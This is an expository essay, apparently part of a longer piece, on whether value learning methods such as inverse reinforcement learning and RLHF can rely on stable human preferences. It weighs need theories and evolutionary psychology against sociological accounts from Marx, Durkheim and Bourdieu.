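# Whether human preferences have a stable biological basis that value learning can rely on

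## What value learning assumes about human preferences

Value learning aims to have an AI system infer what people value, largely from what they do, and act on it. The alternative is to write the values down in advance, but engineers have found it hard to write a formula that leads to the wanted behaviour in every case. People make choices all day, and each one looks like a small piece of evidence about what they care about.

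A choice is evidence about anything beyond the moment it was made only if something that led to it persists. A woman's lunches last March help predict her lunches next March if her reasons for choosing them persist. Other people's lunches help predict hers if they share some of those reasons. Biologists, psychologists and social scientists have long disagreed about how much of what drives people's choices persists and where it comes from.

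### From a choice to a reward

Suppose a nurse walks into a hospital canteen that offers lentil soup and a burger, and she takes the soup. Anyone watching would guess that she likes soup better, or at least did today. A value-learning system makes the same guess with numbers. It assumes that she has a reward function R, a formula that scores each outcome by how good it is for her, and it assumes a rule that links scores to choices. In the usual rule, she picks option a with probability proportional to exp(βR(a)):

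P(a) = exp(βR(a)) / Σ exp(βR(b)), where the sum runs over everything on the menu.

The number β measures how closely her choices follow her rewards. If the soup scores one point more than the burger, she takes the soup 73% of the time when β is 1 and 95% of the time when β is 3. When β is zero she chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she takes the burger approaches zero. Researchers call this rule Boltzmann rationality, after a formula in statistical physics. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still describes it as the standard model of human decision-making, and notes that standard approaches treat β as a fixed parameter.

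*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives one derivation of the exponential formula. If a person perceives the worth of each option with a random error that follows a Gumbel distribution, and takes whatever looks best at that instant, the formula follows exactly. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives it instead as the description that assumes least about someone whose choices are, on average, within a set distance of the best. These derivations are reasons to find the formula natural, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way. The formula also implies that the odds of choosing soup over a burger depend only on the scores of those two options, so adding a salad to the menu doesn't change them. This simplifies the mathematics, but it means the formula can't represent a menu that changes what the nurse likes.

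Learning runs the rule backwards. Let the system begin undecided between two hypotheses, that soup is one point better or that the burger is, with β at 1. One bowl of soup moves the odds to about 2.7 to 1 in favour of soup. After ten lunches, eight of them soup, the odds stand at about 400 to 1. (Strictly, the lunches pin down only β times the difference in score, which is the mildest of the limits on inferring rewards from behaviour.)

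Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) applies the same reasoning to behaviour where the options aren't listed. If someone crosses a room and walks around the rug, the system treats the path as a choice from all the paths that person could have taken, and looks for a reward function under which it was a good one. When one action leads to others, the score also has to include later rewards. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) replaces R(a) with the total reward a person can expect after taking the action, with later rewards counting for less. Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to behaviour not meant to communicate, such as lining up shoes by the front door or pushing a robot away. Chatbot developers mostly use a closely related method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare two answers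 and mark the better one. With two options, the choice rule has the same form, and statisticians call it the Bradley–Terry model.

### What has to stay fixed

Ten lunches gave more evidence about R than one because the calculation multiplied ten probabilities that all depended on the same R. If each day had its own R, unrelated to the others, the tenth lunch would add no evidence about R on the first nine days.

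Suppose the eight soups in ten were winter lunches, and in summer the nurse takes soup twice in ten. A reward function fitted to the winter lunches alone scores soup about 1.4 points above burgers, and one fitted to the summer lunches scores it about 1.4 points below. A reward function fitted to all twenty lunches, ten soups and ten burgers, scores the two equally, which is wrong for both seasons. The same happens if the two sets of lunches come from two hospitals or two nurses.

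A modeller can repair this by explaining the preference through a more basic one. Perhaps the person likes to be comfortably warm, and soup helps with that only in winter. Then R over dishes changes with the season but R over body temperature doesn't, and the learner can pool data across seasons again. The modeller can repeat this step, but always ends up holding something constant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats human values as "neither fixed nor universal" and simulates users whose values drift towards those of their neighbours, towards whatever suits their surroundings, and towards their AI assistant's picture of them. Yet in its equations the strength of the pull from neighbours and surroundings is constant, so the fixed part is now the rule by which values change.

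Existing techniques use "a single, static reward function", according to *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024). RLHF began as a method for learning from one person, but developers nearly always use it with judgements from many labellers at once, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They add that the usual methods treat preferences as static and "asocial", meaning independent of other people's preferences and of social norms. They think this is reasonable for short interactions that can be separated from their social setting, but untrue in general.

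R may vary even within one person. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The 404 participants in the analysis gave valid answers in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, including six that appeared every time. On average, people changed their answer to an identical case 6–20% of the time, more often when the case involved many trade-offs. This alone doesn't rule out a fixed R, because the choice rule already predicts some inconsistency, mostly where two options score nearly alike, which is roughly the pattern here.

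Their other result is harder to reconcile with the assumption that preferences are stable. The researchers fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session, and the further apart two sessions were, the more the models differed. Steady noise should produce about the same difference whatever the gap between sessions. Some participants seem to have considered fewer factors in later sessions. This could reflect tiredness or a considered view taking shape, and the choices alone don't show which. Two weeks of hypothetical choices about kidneys are also weak evidence of how a person's preferences change over forty years, or after a move to another country.

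### Preference, need, drive and value

So what might the fixed thing be? "What the nurse wants" covers at least four candidates.

A person's **preference** is a ranking of options, such as soup over a burger, which she shows by choosing or by stating it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this a thin concept because it specifies that one option ranks above another but not why. Even the kind of ranking is unclear, since she might enjoy burgers more and still judge the soup the better lunch.

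A **need** is something whose lack harms her whether or not she wants it. She needs energy and protein even on a shift too frantic for her to feel hungry. Writers on human needs call the soup a satisfier, meaning the particular good, practice or institution by which a society meets a need. A canteen in another country would meet the same need with rice and fish.

Hunger is an **innate drive**, a motivation with genetically determined triggers. People feel it without being taught when their energy runs low, and it pushes them towards food in general rather than a specific food such as lentils. Drives and needs often occur together, but not always. The human body needs iodine, yet people who live where the soil has little of it can develop goitre without ever craving iodine. Hunger can also keep a well-fed person eating more than they need.

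A **value** is something she treats as worth pursuing or honouring on reflection, as distinct from a momentary want. Say she grew up in a household that ate no meat and still believes, after thinking about it, that killing an animal for food is wrong. That belief explains why she chose the soup, and it would also explain other choices, such as which shoes she buys. A value can also work against a drive, as when she eats nothing on a fast day despite being as hungry as usual.

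All four are consistent with her choosing soup eight times out of ten, but they predict different choices once the kitchen starts putting ham in the soup. A system that has stored "soup over burger" or "hungry, needs protein" will still bring her the ham soup. Only a system that has learned the value behind her choices will look for something else.

### Innate, universal, stable

People who argue that human wants have a biological basis may be claiming that some motive is innate, that everyone has it, or that it lasts a lifetime. They often make these claims together, and everyday thinking encourages this, because calling a trait innate ordinarily suggests that it turns out the same whatever the upbringing and that every member of the species has it. In *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008) gave people with no training in biology scenarios about how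 birds develop their song, to test whether the word expresses a folk theory of an animal's "inner nature". Specialists haven't agreed on a concept to replace the everyday one. Psychologists usually contrast "innate" with "learned", while biologists usually contrast it with "acquired". *Innateness* gives the example of a scratch, which is acquired but not learned.

A preference can be innate, universal or lasting without being all three. An infant's urge to suckle is innate and practically universal, but it disappears within a few years. Some people inherit a strong sensitivity to the bitterness of certain vegetables and dislike them for it, while others don't, so a distaste can have an innate source without being universal. People everywhere want something to carry water in, but this preference need not be innate, because water runs through everyone's fingers and people arrive at the same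 solution. A person's refusal of meat may last from childhood to death, though it is neither innate nor universal.

Each claim would also justify a different use of behavioural data. If a motive is stable within a life, the system may pool one person's choices across years, and if it is universal, the system may pool choices across people. Innateness alone justifies neither, but it could be a reason to expect a motive to persist in conditions nobody has yet observed, such as a new economy. This is a large part of why the biological claim attracts people who want to learn values from behaviour.

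### What alignment papers take values to be

The research literature mostly doesn't specify which of these things value learning is meant to learn. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in accordance with human values, and recorded the theory of value implicit in each. They started from four highly cited papers on training models with human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, sorted these by citation count, and excluded those that mention value alignment only in passing. Two annotators scored each remaining paper on 13 questions.

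| What the paper does | Share of the 94 papers |
|---|---|
| Neither defines nor describes "values" | 79% |
| Uses preferences as a stand-in for values | 82% |
| Treats values as measurable | 90% |
| Uses utility maximization (choosing whatever scores highest) | 87% |
| Names no specific group whose values count | 91% |
| Treats values as static | 53% |

Some of these scores are more reliable than others. The annotators agreed 89% of the time on whether values are measurable, but only 51% of the time on whether a paper treats values as static or dynamic, which is barely better than chance. The rubric also counts values as static when a paper doesn't explain how they change, even if the paper never claims they are static. Smart and colleagues put overall agreement at around 85%, yet the fifteen figures in their own table average about 70%. Three of the four starting papers have "human preferences"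 or "human feedback" in the title, and papers that cite them will lean towards preference methods. The 82% is therefore a fair description of the RLHF tradition, but a less reliable one of alignment research as a whole.

A second review, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2026), supports the finding about definitions. It covered 172 papers from a different database and found that definitions of value alignment were diverse and often shallow, where papers gave one at all. Researchers sometimes leave values undefined deliberately. In one paper from the sample of Smart and colleagues, the researchers openly assume that they can align a superhuman model well enough to avoid catastrophe without first settling what human values are. That may be right about catastrophes, but it doesn't help with the ham soup. Because values are so often left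 undefined, most of this literature has assumed a fixed R without arguing for one.

### Where the disagreement lies

Two families of views would fill the gap differently. The first holds that humans share needs and drives that persist under every social arrangement. Societies satisfy these needs in different ways, with soup in one place and fish in another, but a value learner might find a common core beneath the variety. The second holds that what individuals want is formed by social structure, the lasting pattern of institutions, roles, norms and material positions in which people live. On this view, the nurse's wage, the canteen's menu, her family's religion and what people in her job eat at midday created her desire, rather than just providing outlets for one she already had. Views of this second kind are structuralist in a sense unrelated to structuralism in linguistics.

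The families disagree over whether human preferences have a stable basis. Whether behaviour can reveal such a basis is a separate question for a system that learns from behaviour. The need for iodine is as stable as anything in human biology, yet a complete record of what people in a region with widespread goitre chose to eat might show no trace of it. Behaviour can also be predictable without reflecting a stable basis. Lunch choices in one canteen over a year, for example, may be very predictable only because of that year's menu and prices.

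## The case for needs that persist in every society

Researchers who think that human preferences rest on something stable have argued for it in two ways. Need theorists ask what every person must have to avoid being harmed, whatever she happens to want. Evolutionary psychologists start from genes and ask which parts of the human mind could differ from one person to the next. It's possible to accept one argument and reject the other.

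### What anyone needs in order to act

*A Theory of Human Need* (1991), by the philosopher Len Doyal and the political economist Ian Gough, is one of the most careful statements of need theory. They accept that people's goals vary enormously, and look for what a person must have to pursue any goal at all.

Whatever people want from life, they pursue it among others, perhaps as colleagues or members of a congregation. Doyal and Gough define serious harm as being unable to take part in that social life, rather than by how bad a person feels. Taking part in any society requires a working body and some ability to decide what to do and how to do it, so they conclude that physical health and autonomy are basic needs everywhere.

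A person has autonomy in this fairly modest sense if she can form aims, hold beliefs about how to reach them, and act on those beliefs. How much she has depends on her mental health, the opportunities open to her and how well she understands her own culture. Doyal and Gough add a more demanding kind, critical autonomy, which is the ability to question the rules of one's society and help to change them. Every culture needs the modest kind, because even a soldier under orders has to work out what the order requires. The need for critical autonomy is easier to dispute, since a society may last for centuries while most of its members never exercise it.

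Health and autonomy are too general to settle what anyone should provide. Doyal and Gough therefore identify the properties of goods, services and relationships that contribute to health and autonomy in all cultures, which they call intermediate needs. They list eleven: nutritious food and clean water, protective housing, safe work, a safe physical environment, health care, security in childhood, close relationships, physical security, economic security, education, and safe birth control and childbearing. The list leaves out specific ways of meeting these needs, such as lentil soup, which they call satisfiers.

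Doyal and Gough exclude sexual relationships, a popular candidate, from their list of needs because some people live healthy and autonomous lives without them. They also do not infer needs from drives, since people can need something, such as iodine, without craving it. This makes the theory harder to refute with facts about motivation, but it leaves a value learner with no guarantee that people's choices will reveal their needs.

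Relativists object that "serious harm" is itself a cultural notion. Doyal and Gough answer that many relativists also condemn regimes for starving or terrorising people, which relies on a standard of harm that crosses cultures. This answer works against anyone who wants to keep condemning such regimes. A relativist who is willing to stop can still maintain the objection, but she would have to explain how a person could take part in social life while dead or delirious.

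### Fixed needs and changing satisfiers

In *Human Scale Development* (1991), the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef distinguishes needs from satisfiers, the means by which people meet them. He lists nine needs: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Food and shelter count as satisfiers of subsistence. He thinks the nine needs are the same in every culture and historical period, and that only the satisfiers change. One satisfier can meet several needs, as breastfeeding does when it gives a baby food, protection and affection.

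Max-Neef also sorts satisfiers by how well they work. Pseudo-satisfiers give a false sense of having met a need, and he lists fashions and fads as pseudo-satisfiers of identity. Other satisfiers destroy what they are supposed to secure, and his example is an arms race that governments pursue in the name of protection. Suppose someone buys new clothes every month, hoping to feel surer of who she is. A system that learns from her purchases will correctly record a strong preference for clothes, but if Max-Neef is right, helping her buy more of them won't do her much good.

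Max-Neef thinks needs change at the pace of human evolution. Of his nine needs, he thinks identity and freedom probably came later than the rest, and that a need for transcendence may one day become universal too. Change that slow makes no difference to a system serving people now alive. A more serious weakness is that he gives no test that could remove an item from the list, so someone who thinks that beauty belongs on it, or that idleness doesn't, can't settle the question by experiment.

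Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed out of experiments on motivation, does supply tests. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they define needs as innate psychological nutriments that people must have for growth and well-being. The three needs they name are competence, a sense of being effective in what one does; relatedness, a sense of caring for others and being cared for in return; and autonomy, which means acting willingly. A daughter who gladly follows her parents' advice is therefore acting autonomously. Deci and Ryan treat autonomy as an experience, whereas Doyal and Gough treat it as an ability, so the two theories are less similar than the shared word suggests.

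In this theory, something is a need only if having it improves people's well-being and frustrating it makes them worse off, in every culture and whether or not they say they value it. Wanting it badly isn't enough. A need must also explain something that the other needs don't. Martela and Ryan (2020), in *Distinguishing between basic psychological needs and basic wellness enhancers*, applied these criteria to beneficence, the sense of doing good for other people. People who had more of it reported greater well-being. But frustrated beneficence wasn't associated with ill-being once the researchers accounted for autonomy, competence and relatedness, so they didn't add it to the list of needs.

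| | Doyal and Gough | Max-Neef | Deci and Ryan |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes something a need | People can't take part in any society without it | It recurs in every culture and period | Its frustration harms well-being everywhere |
| Close relationships | Intermediate need | Basic need (affection) | Basic need (relatedness) |
| Leisure | Not listed | Basic need (idleness) | Not listed |
| What would remove an entry | People staying healthy and autonomous without it | No test given | People suffering no harm when they go without it |

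Close relationships appear in all three columns even though the theorists used different methods, which strengthens the case for them. But much of the evidence behind Deci and Ryan's column comes from questionnaires in which the same people rate how autonomous they feel and how well their lives are going, and a cheerful person may rate both highly. The claim that the pattern is universal also depends on results from many countries.

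### Why complex machinery must be shared

Need theorists can describe the needs people share without explaining why they share them. Apart from identical twins, no two people have the same genes, so it isn't obvious why they should have the same kind of mind, with the same psychological needs. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, argue that human genetic variety can't extend to the design of anything complicated.

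Their argument concerns adaptations, meaning features that became established because they helped their bearers, or their bearers' relatives, to reproduce. A complex adaptation such as the eye has many parts that work only in combination, and building one takes hundreds or thousands of genes. Suppose, to keep the sum small, that ten genes were enough, that each was useless without the other nine, and that half of the population carried each gene, independently of the rest. The share of people with all ten would be

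0.5¹⁰ = 1/1,024, or about 0.1%.

Everyone else would have parts of a mechanism that didn't work.

The few people who had all ten genes couldn't reliably pass on the full set, either. If a woman has one copy of each gene and her partner has none, each gene has an even chance of reaching their child, so the child has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten. Sexual recombination, the reshuffling of genes that takes place whenever two people have a child, can break up in one generation a combination that took centuries to form.

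The more genes an adaptation needs, the more common each gene must be. If an adaptation needs fifty genes and 90% of people carry each, only about 0.5% of people will have all fifty. For 95% of people to have the full set, about 99.9% must carry each gene. Nearly everyone has working eyes, lungs and a pancreas, so the genes that build them must be nearly universal. Tooby and Cosmides see no reason why the machinery of the mind should be different.

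The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gives a version of the argument that also explains how a population could reach this state. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) points out that other genes are part of a gene's environment. If gene B helps only people who also have gene A, then B can't spread much until A is common. He gives a numerical example in an earlier post, *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*. Suppose B gives a 5% reproductive advantage to people who have A and none to people who don't. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, and its chance of ever spreading to everyone is about 0.1%. By the same formula, that chance would be 10% if everyone already had A. Complex adaptations therefore evolve one gene at a time, with each new gene depending on genes that almost everyone already has.

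Heritability, which psychologists often use to look for innate traits, can miss the ones that everyone shares. It measures how much of the difference between people goes with differences in their genes. Tooby and Cosmides point out that the number of legs people have at birth has a heritability of zero because it hardly varies, even though genes build legs. Heritable differences in temper might likewise reflect different settings of a mechanism for aggression that everyone has, with some people angering more easily than others.

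The argument must also account for genetic variation among people. Tooby and Cosmides attribute much of it to parasites, which breed so fast that they can adapt to a host's chemistry within that host's lifetime. Children whose proteins differ from their parents' are harder for their parents' parasites to infect. Tooby and Cosmides compare this to three houses built from the same floor plan in wood, brick and stone. Termites from the wooden house can't eat the brick one, but people would find the same rooms in the same places in all three.

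### Exceptions and a disputed premise

Men and women both carry almost all the genes for building either sex, although they are the obvious exception to a single design. A switch on the Y chromosome determines which set of genes becomes active. In alligators, the temperature at which the eggs incubate determines the sex of the young, without a genetic switch. Tooby and Cosmides accept that a switch could also choose between two personalities, each an adaptation, but they rule out two personalities that rest on different large collections of genes.

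Commenters on Yudkowsky's post raised the related possibility that some types of people do well only while they are rare. An aggressive person may prosper among peaceful people but do badly among other aggressive ones, so neither type ever replaces the other. Tooby and Cosmides accept that such mixtures can last, but think an environmental cue will usually be a better way to determine a person's type than a gene, which fixes it at conception.

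Genes that lie close together on a chromosome can also be inherited as a group, which weakens the assumption of independence. In the ruff, a wading bird, a block of more than a hundred genes is inherited almost intact and produces males with different plumage and courtship. So Tooby and Cosmides go too far in claiming that such a thing can't happen "in principle". Their claim that nobody had observed a block of that kind behind a complex adaptation in humans is easier to defend.

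A larger doubt is how much of the mind consists of complex, specialised machinery. If people mostly have a general ability to learn, the argument shows that this ability is universal but does not show what they learn to want. Tooby and Cosmides argue that a mind made only of general-purpose procedures could not work. They drew partly on the AI of their day, when programmers were finding that even moving a few blocks around took elaborate built-in procedures. That evidence is weaker now, because neural networks learn to recognise objects and use language with little machinery specific to either task, though they train on far more text than any child hears.

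Tooby and Cosmides' better argument is that learning itself requires something innate. A girl with no innate bias might copy her father as easily as her mother, so anyone who claims that girls learn how to behave by watching their parents has assumed a mechanism that compares the parents and favours one of them. They conclude that every theory of social influence depends on a theory of innate mechanisms. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't establish how detailed those mechanisms are. A rule such as "want what the people around you want" would be innate and universal, but it would leave the content of everyone's desires to society.

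An adaptation is different from a need. Tooby and Cosmides explicitly explain adaptations by their contribution to reproduction, which is a different standard from happiness, health or long life. A liking for sugar and fat served people well when both were scarce, but it can work against the need for health where both are cheap. The evolutionary argument can support the claim that people share certain motives, but calling those motives needs also requires showing that people suffer when they go unmet.

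### One mechanism, different customs

Tooby and Cosmides explain how human customs could vary even if everyone has the same innate psychology. They distinguish innate psychology from manifest psychology, which is what a person actually thinks, feels and does. Innate psychology consists of procedures that respond to information about the surroundings, so the same procedure gives different results in different places. In their example, diet determines whether a female ant becomes a worker or a queen, but no diet will turn her into a dog.

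Tooby and Cosmides use the term "evoked culture" for behavior that a community shares because its members' evolved mechanisms respond to the same conditions. Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, give the example of a community that runs short of food. Each person has mechanisms, shaped by evolution, for noticing scarcity and adjusting to it. Many people separately become more concerned to conserve what they have, more interested in ways of preserving food, and more likely to see lavish feasts as wasteful. A visitor would see a thrifty culture, though in principle it could have arisen without anyone copying anyone else.

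This would help a value learner. It could treat people's rankings of feasts and food stores, R, as the output of a function, R = f(conditions), that is the same everywhere even though the rankings differ. If it recorded how much food each village had, it could work out f from rich and hungry villages together, much as a liking for warmth could explain the nurse's lunches in both seasons.

Shared mechanisms could also produce lasting differences between individuals. Tooby and Cosmides discuss sexual jealousy, which they treat as a hypothetical mechanism that responds to signs of infidelity. A man whose circumstances never trigger it may never feel jealous. Another man, who thinks his wife could easily find someone better, may become sensitive to much weaker signs and stay that way for as long as he thinks so. The same mechanism would explain both men, but a value-learning system that observed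 only the first would find no evidence of it and would struggle to predict what he'd do if his marriage were in trouble.

In a 1992 essay, Tooby and Cosmides illustrated an extreme form of the idea with a jukebox that plays different tunes in different places, all from one list installed in advance. Critics have sometimes taken the jukebox for their whole theory of culture. Nettle and Heintz reply that Tooby and Cosmides themselves called it unrealistically extreme, and explain what it leaves out. Experience can change evolved mechanisms. When children learn to read, for example, circuits that evolved to recognise objects begin to recognise letters. People also influence one another, so two communities that differ trivially today may have very different traditions in a few decades. Once a tradition such as writing or a legal code exists, the next generation grows up in a changed environment.

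Nettle and Heintz conclude that all culture is partly evoked and partly passed on. This is more believable than the jukebox, but it gives a value learner much less to rely on. If experience alters the mechanisms, then f also depends on past experience, and recording present conditions won't be enough to recover it. In their account, what evolution fixes includes the kinds of information a mechanism responds to, the principles by which it processes that information, and "perhaps the goal states". This leaves open whether evolution fixes the goal states, which are what a value learner is trying to find.

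### From shared minds to shared values

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes a goal for a very powerful AI that would depend on how much people have in common. The AI would work out "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more like the people we wish we were, and had grown up further together. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B, so his extrapolated volition is for box B. The AI would do this for everyone and act where the results agreed.

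In Yudkowsky's proposal, agreement depends on how strong and clear people's wishes are as well as how many people share them, so a strong and clear wish held by 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60%. He also allows for "spread", his term for unpredictability in a person's extrapolated wishes. Where spread is high, the AI should leave options open. He admits that enough spread would make the whole proposal fail, because there would be nothing that humanity as a whole wanted.

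Psychological unity would make that failure less likely. Yudkowsky calls our shared emotional psychology an invisible background assumption of human dealings, and in the 2008 post he cites the anthropologist Donald Brown's list of human universals. He remarks that if explorers found a tribe whose members joked, kept secrets and became jealous, nobody would think it worth reporting. If two people with the same mental machinery disagree because one of them has the facts wrong, as Fred did, telling both of them the truth should bring them into agreement. However, the 2004 essay doesn't make the argument from recombination, and the link between the two pieces is an inference. When one reader of the 2008 post guessed that it was preparing the way for a more or less objective human morality, Yudkowsky seems to have replied that it wasn't.

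The same reader reasonably objected that what all humans have in common can't settle a dispute between two of them, since both sides have it. People who agree on every fact may still differ because their upbringings calibrated the same mechanisms differently, and it's unclear whether thinking faster would undo this. Yudkowsky himself considers the possibility that 80% of extrapolated humanity would turn out selfish and vote to exclude the rest.

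The recombination argument still permits small genetic differences. *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (Sotala, 2010) summarises an objection from Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's book *The 10,000 Year Explosion*. Cochran and Harpending grant that 50,000 years is probably too short for a new complex adaptation, but argue that minor ones can spread quickly and have large effects. They say that 7,000 to 8,000 years ago nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene for digesting milk as an adult, and that about 80% of people there have it now. They also cite a Russian scientist who bred tame foxes from wild ones in forty years, though his selection was much stronger than natural selection usually is.

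Tooby and Cosmides had already conceded the principle, using the gene for digesting milk as an example and saying that the best threshold for anger is unlikely to be exactly the same everywhere. They expected such changes to be slow and to need long periods of stable conditions, so the dispute is largely about how fast they happen. Cochran and Harpending also make claims about how particular populations differ mentally, but those claims would need separate evidence, and Sotala's objection doesn't depend on them.

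Small differences matter for value learning because a ranking can flip when a weight shifts slightly. Suppose two nurses care only about money and company. An extra shift scores 8 for money and 2 for company, and an evening with friends scores 2 and 8. A nurse who gives money a weight of 0.6 and company 0.4 values the shift at 5.6 and the evening at 4.4, so she works. Her colleague has the opposite weights and spends the evening with friends. An observer who knew everything about the design they share could not tell which of them would take the shift. This is true whether the difference in weights came from genes or from childhood.

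A more ambitious proposal from alignment circles uses evolutionary psychology to define what AI should learn. It defines human values as the evolved adaptations that concern which outcomes people prefer. These include a taste for flowers and mild weather, and also a sense of fairness, which lets unrelated people live together. The definition is attractive because scientists could investigate human values without first settling moral philosophy. The theory would also help them identify mistakes, such as a craving for sugar that no longer suits the conditions in which people live, but it doesn't specify what to do about them. For serious cases, the proposed fallback is what people would want if they knew more, which is close to Yudkowsky's starting point.

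The case for persistent needs has two large limitations. Much of evolutionary psychology still consists of plausible hypotheses that researchers haven't properly tested. And even a finished science would yield only a partial ordering of outcomes, ranking some pairs but not others. Human moral intuitions rank human extinction as worse than nearly everything else, but they don't determine how a society should trade individual rights against group cohesion, and societies that share those intuitions have settled that question differently.

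Suppose human nature ranks ten possible futures above extinction but doesn't rank them against one another. They can be put in strict order in 10!, or 3,628,800, ways, all compatible with the preferences that evolution supplied. An AI system that had learned this partial ordering perfectly could use it to rule out killing everyone, but not to choose among the ten futures.

### How much the lists rule out

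Sceptics suspect that lists of needs are universal only because they are vague. They might say that "identity" appears in every society because almost anything people do can count as expressing it. A fair way to check is to ask, for each need on a list, what evidence would show that a society lacked it.

Some of the needs on Doyal and Gough's list are specific. Nutrition, for example, includes a requirement for vitamin C that can be measured in a laboratory. An adult who gets none will develop scurvy within months, and about ten milligrams a day prevents it. People have met this requirement with foods as different as oranges, potatoes and raw whale skin, but it applies whatever a society's customs, so nutrition's place on the list doesn't depend on defining it abstractly.

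Psychological needs are harder to judge. Deci and Ryan count autonomy as a need and define it as acting willingly. If they had defined it as independence from one's family, it would not be universal, since plenty of people live contentedly without that. Even if a critic feels that autonomy qualifies only because of how it is defined, the claim can be tested. If it is true, people in any country who obey their families gladly will fare better than people who obey them under pressure. Max-Neef's need for identity can't be tested this way unless someone specifies how to recognise people who lack it and what happens to them. Without that, every society will appear to have met the need in its own way.

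Claims about evoked culture also need to be testable. If a shared mechanism could produce any output under any conditions, no custom could count against it. Nettle and Heintz describe their framework as broad enough to include cases where psychology hardly constrains what a culture contains. The framework as a whole is therefore close to unfalsifiable, and the evidence has to come from particular mechanisms whose responses researchers have specified in advance. Tooby and Cosmides do this for jealousy, predicting that men's and women's answers will fall into two distinct patterns. If the answers didn't, that would count against the mechanism they describe.

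Needs that pass this kind of check are still little help in choosing between satisfiers, the specific ways of meeting a need, because theorists identified the needs by setting satisfiers aside. Even the need for autonomy is only a reason to let the nurse choose her own lunch, not a basis for predicting that she will refuse the ham.

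## The case that social conditions form preferences

Her family's religion explains more about why the nurse would refuse the ham than her biology does. Social theorists generalize from cases like hers and hold that institutions, roles and material positions form what people want. Those with the strongest view doubt that anyone would have definite wants without a society to supply them.

### Society before the individual

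In the sixth of the eleven short notes that make up *Theses on Feuerbach*, written in 1845, Karl Marx argues that the human essence "is no abstraction inherent in each single individual" but is in reality "the ensemble of social relations". He was answering the philosopher Ludwig Feuerbach, who assumed that all humans share an essence and argued that people create God by imagining their own best qualities in a perfect being.

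A serf owes labour to a lord for life, while a factory hand sells his by the week. If Marx is right, they differ in their hopes and fears as well as in what they own, because these relations make them different kinds of people. But his note is only a few lines long and gives no mechanism. *From Philosophical Anthropology to Social Ontology and Back* (2012) recounts that Marx apparently didn't intend the notes for publication in that form, and that Friedrich Engels later printed them with corrections.

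The French sociologist Émile Durkheim explained more exactly how society acts on people. He begins *What is a Social Fact?*, the first chapter of his *Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), by setting aside eating, drinking and sleeping, because everyone does these things and sociology would have nothing of its own to study if they counted as social facts. He reserves the term for ways of acting, thinking and feeling that exist outside any one person and put pressure on her, such as a language or a currency. Someone who tries to pay with last century's coins feels this pressure at once, but most people rarely notice it because their upbringing has made compliance a habit. For example, parents make a child eat and sleep at set hours until she does so unprompted.

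Later in the book, Durkheim criticises writers who explain institutions by individual psychology. Some had traced marriage and the family to inborn jealousy, or to natural affection between parents and children. He replies that these feelings are missing in some societies and vary greatly among the rest, so they must result from the way a society organises families. He thinks individuals contribute only vague predispositions, which society can mould in many directions.

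Durkheim too quickly infers from differences between societies that jealousy has a social origin. The jealousy mechanism that Tooby and Cosmides imagined would also produce no jealousy where nothing triggered it. To support his conclusion, Durkheim needed cases where the triggers were present and jealousy still didn't appear.

### How a class position becomes a taste

The twentieth-century French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu tried to supply the missing mechanism. In *Distinction* (1984), he calls it the habitus, a system of dispositions. A disposition, in his sense, is a lasting tendency that earlier experience has produced, and it is often a habit of the body more than a belief.

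The process starts from a class position, which for Bourdieu includes a family's education and connections as well as its money. A child in that position repeatedly has the same kinds of experience, such as how much food is on the table, how adults talk to officials, and whether anyone expects her to have an opinion. These experiences leave her with dispositions, so that when she later looks at a menu, some dishes look more appetising to her than others without her working out which ones suit people of her class.

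Bourdieu reports that people in the French working class tended to regard fish as unsuitable for men. Fish is light and not filling, so families cooked it mainly for children and invalids. Its bones also force a person to eat in small, careful mouthfuls, while men were supposed to eat heartily. A boy who grew up watching his father eat could therefore come to dislike fish without anyone telling him to.

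Tastes then help to keep people in the same social position. Someone who eats, talks and dresses like his workmates feels at ease with them, and is more likely to marry within the same circle. At a formal dinner with his employer he may feel clumsy, and the other guests may judge him for it. He may decide that such evenings aren't for him and stop accepting invitations. His children grow up with similar food and manners, and the process repeats.

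A simpler explanation is that workers bought heavy food because it was cheap and they did hard physical work. Bourdieu answers that foremen earned more than office clerks but still ate much as manual workers did, while the clerks' tastes were closer to teachers'. This counts against income as the only explanation, but it is weaker evidence for the habitus, since foremen also spent their days among manual workers and may have needed more food than clerks did.

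*Distinction* rests on French data from the 1960s and 1970s (Weininger 2009). *The choice of the necessary* reports sharp class differences in Britain too, in tastes in food, clothes, the home and social life. It treats some working-class tastes as adaptations to deprivation, which philosophers would call adaptive preferences. But surveys of this kind can show only that class and taste are correlated, not that Bourdieu's mechanism connects them.

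If the mechanism works as Bourdieu describes, a preference can be stable without having a biological basis. He compares food tastes to an accent, which people may keep long after leaving the place where they acquired it. A system that learned from forty years of one man's meals might predict his choices very well and still be wrong about a man from another class.

### Unfinished animals

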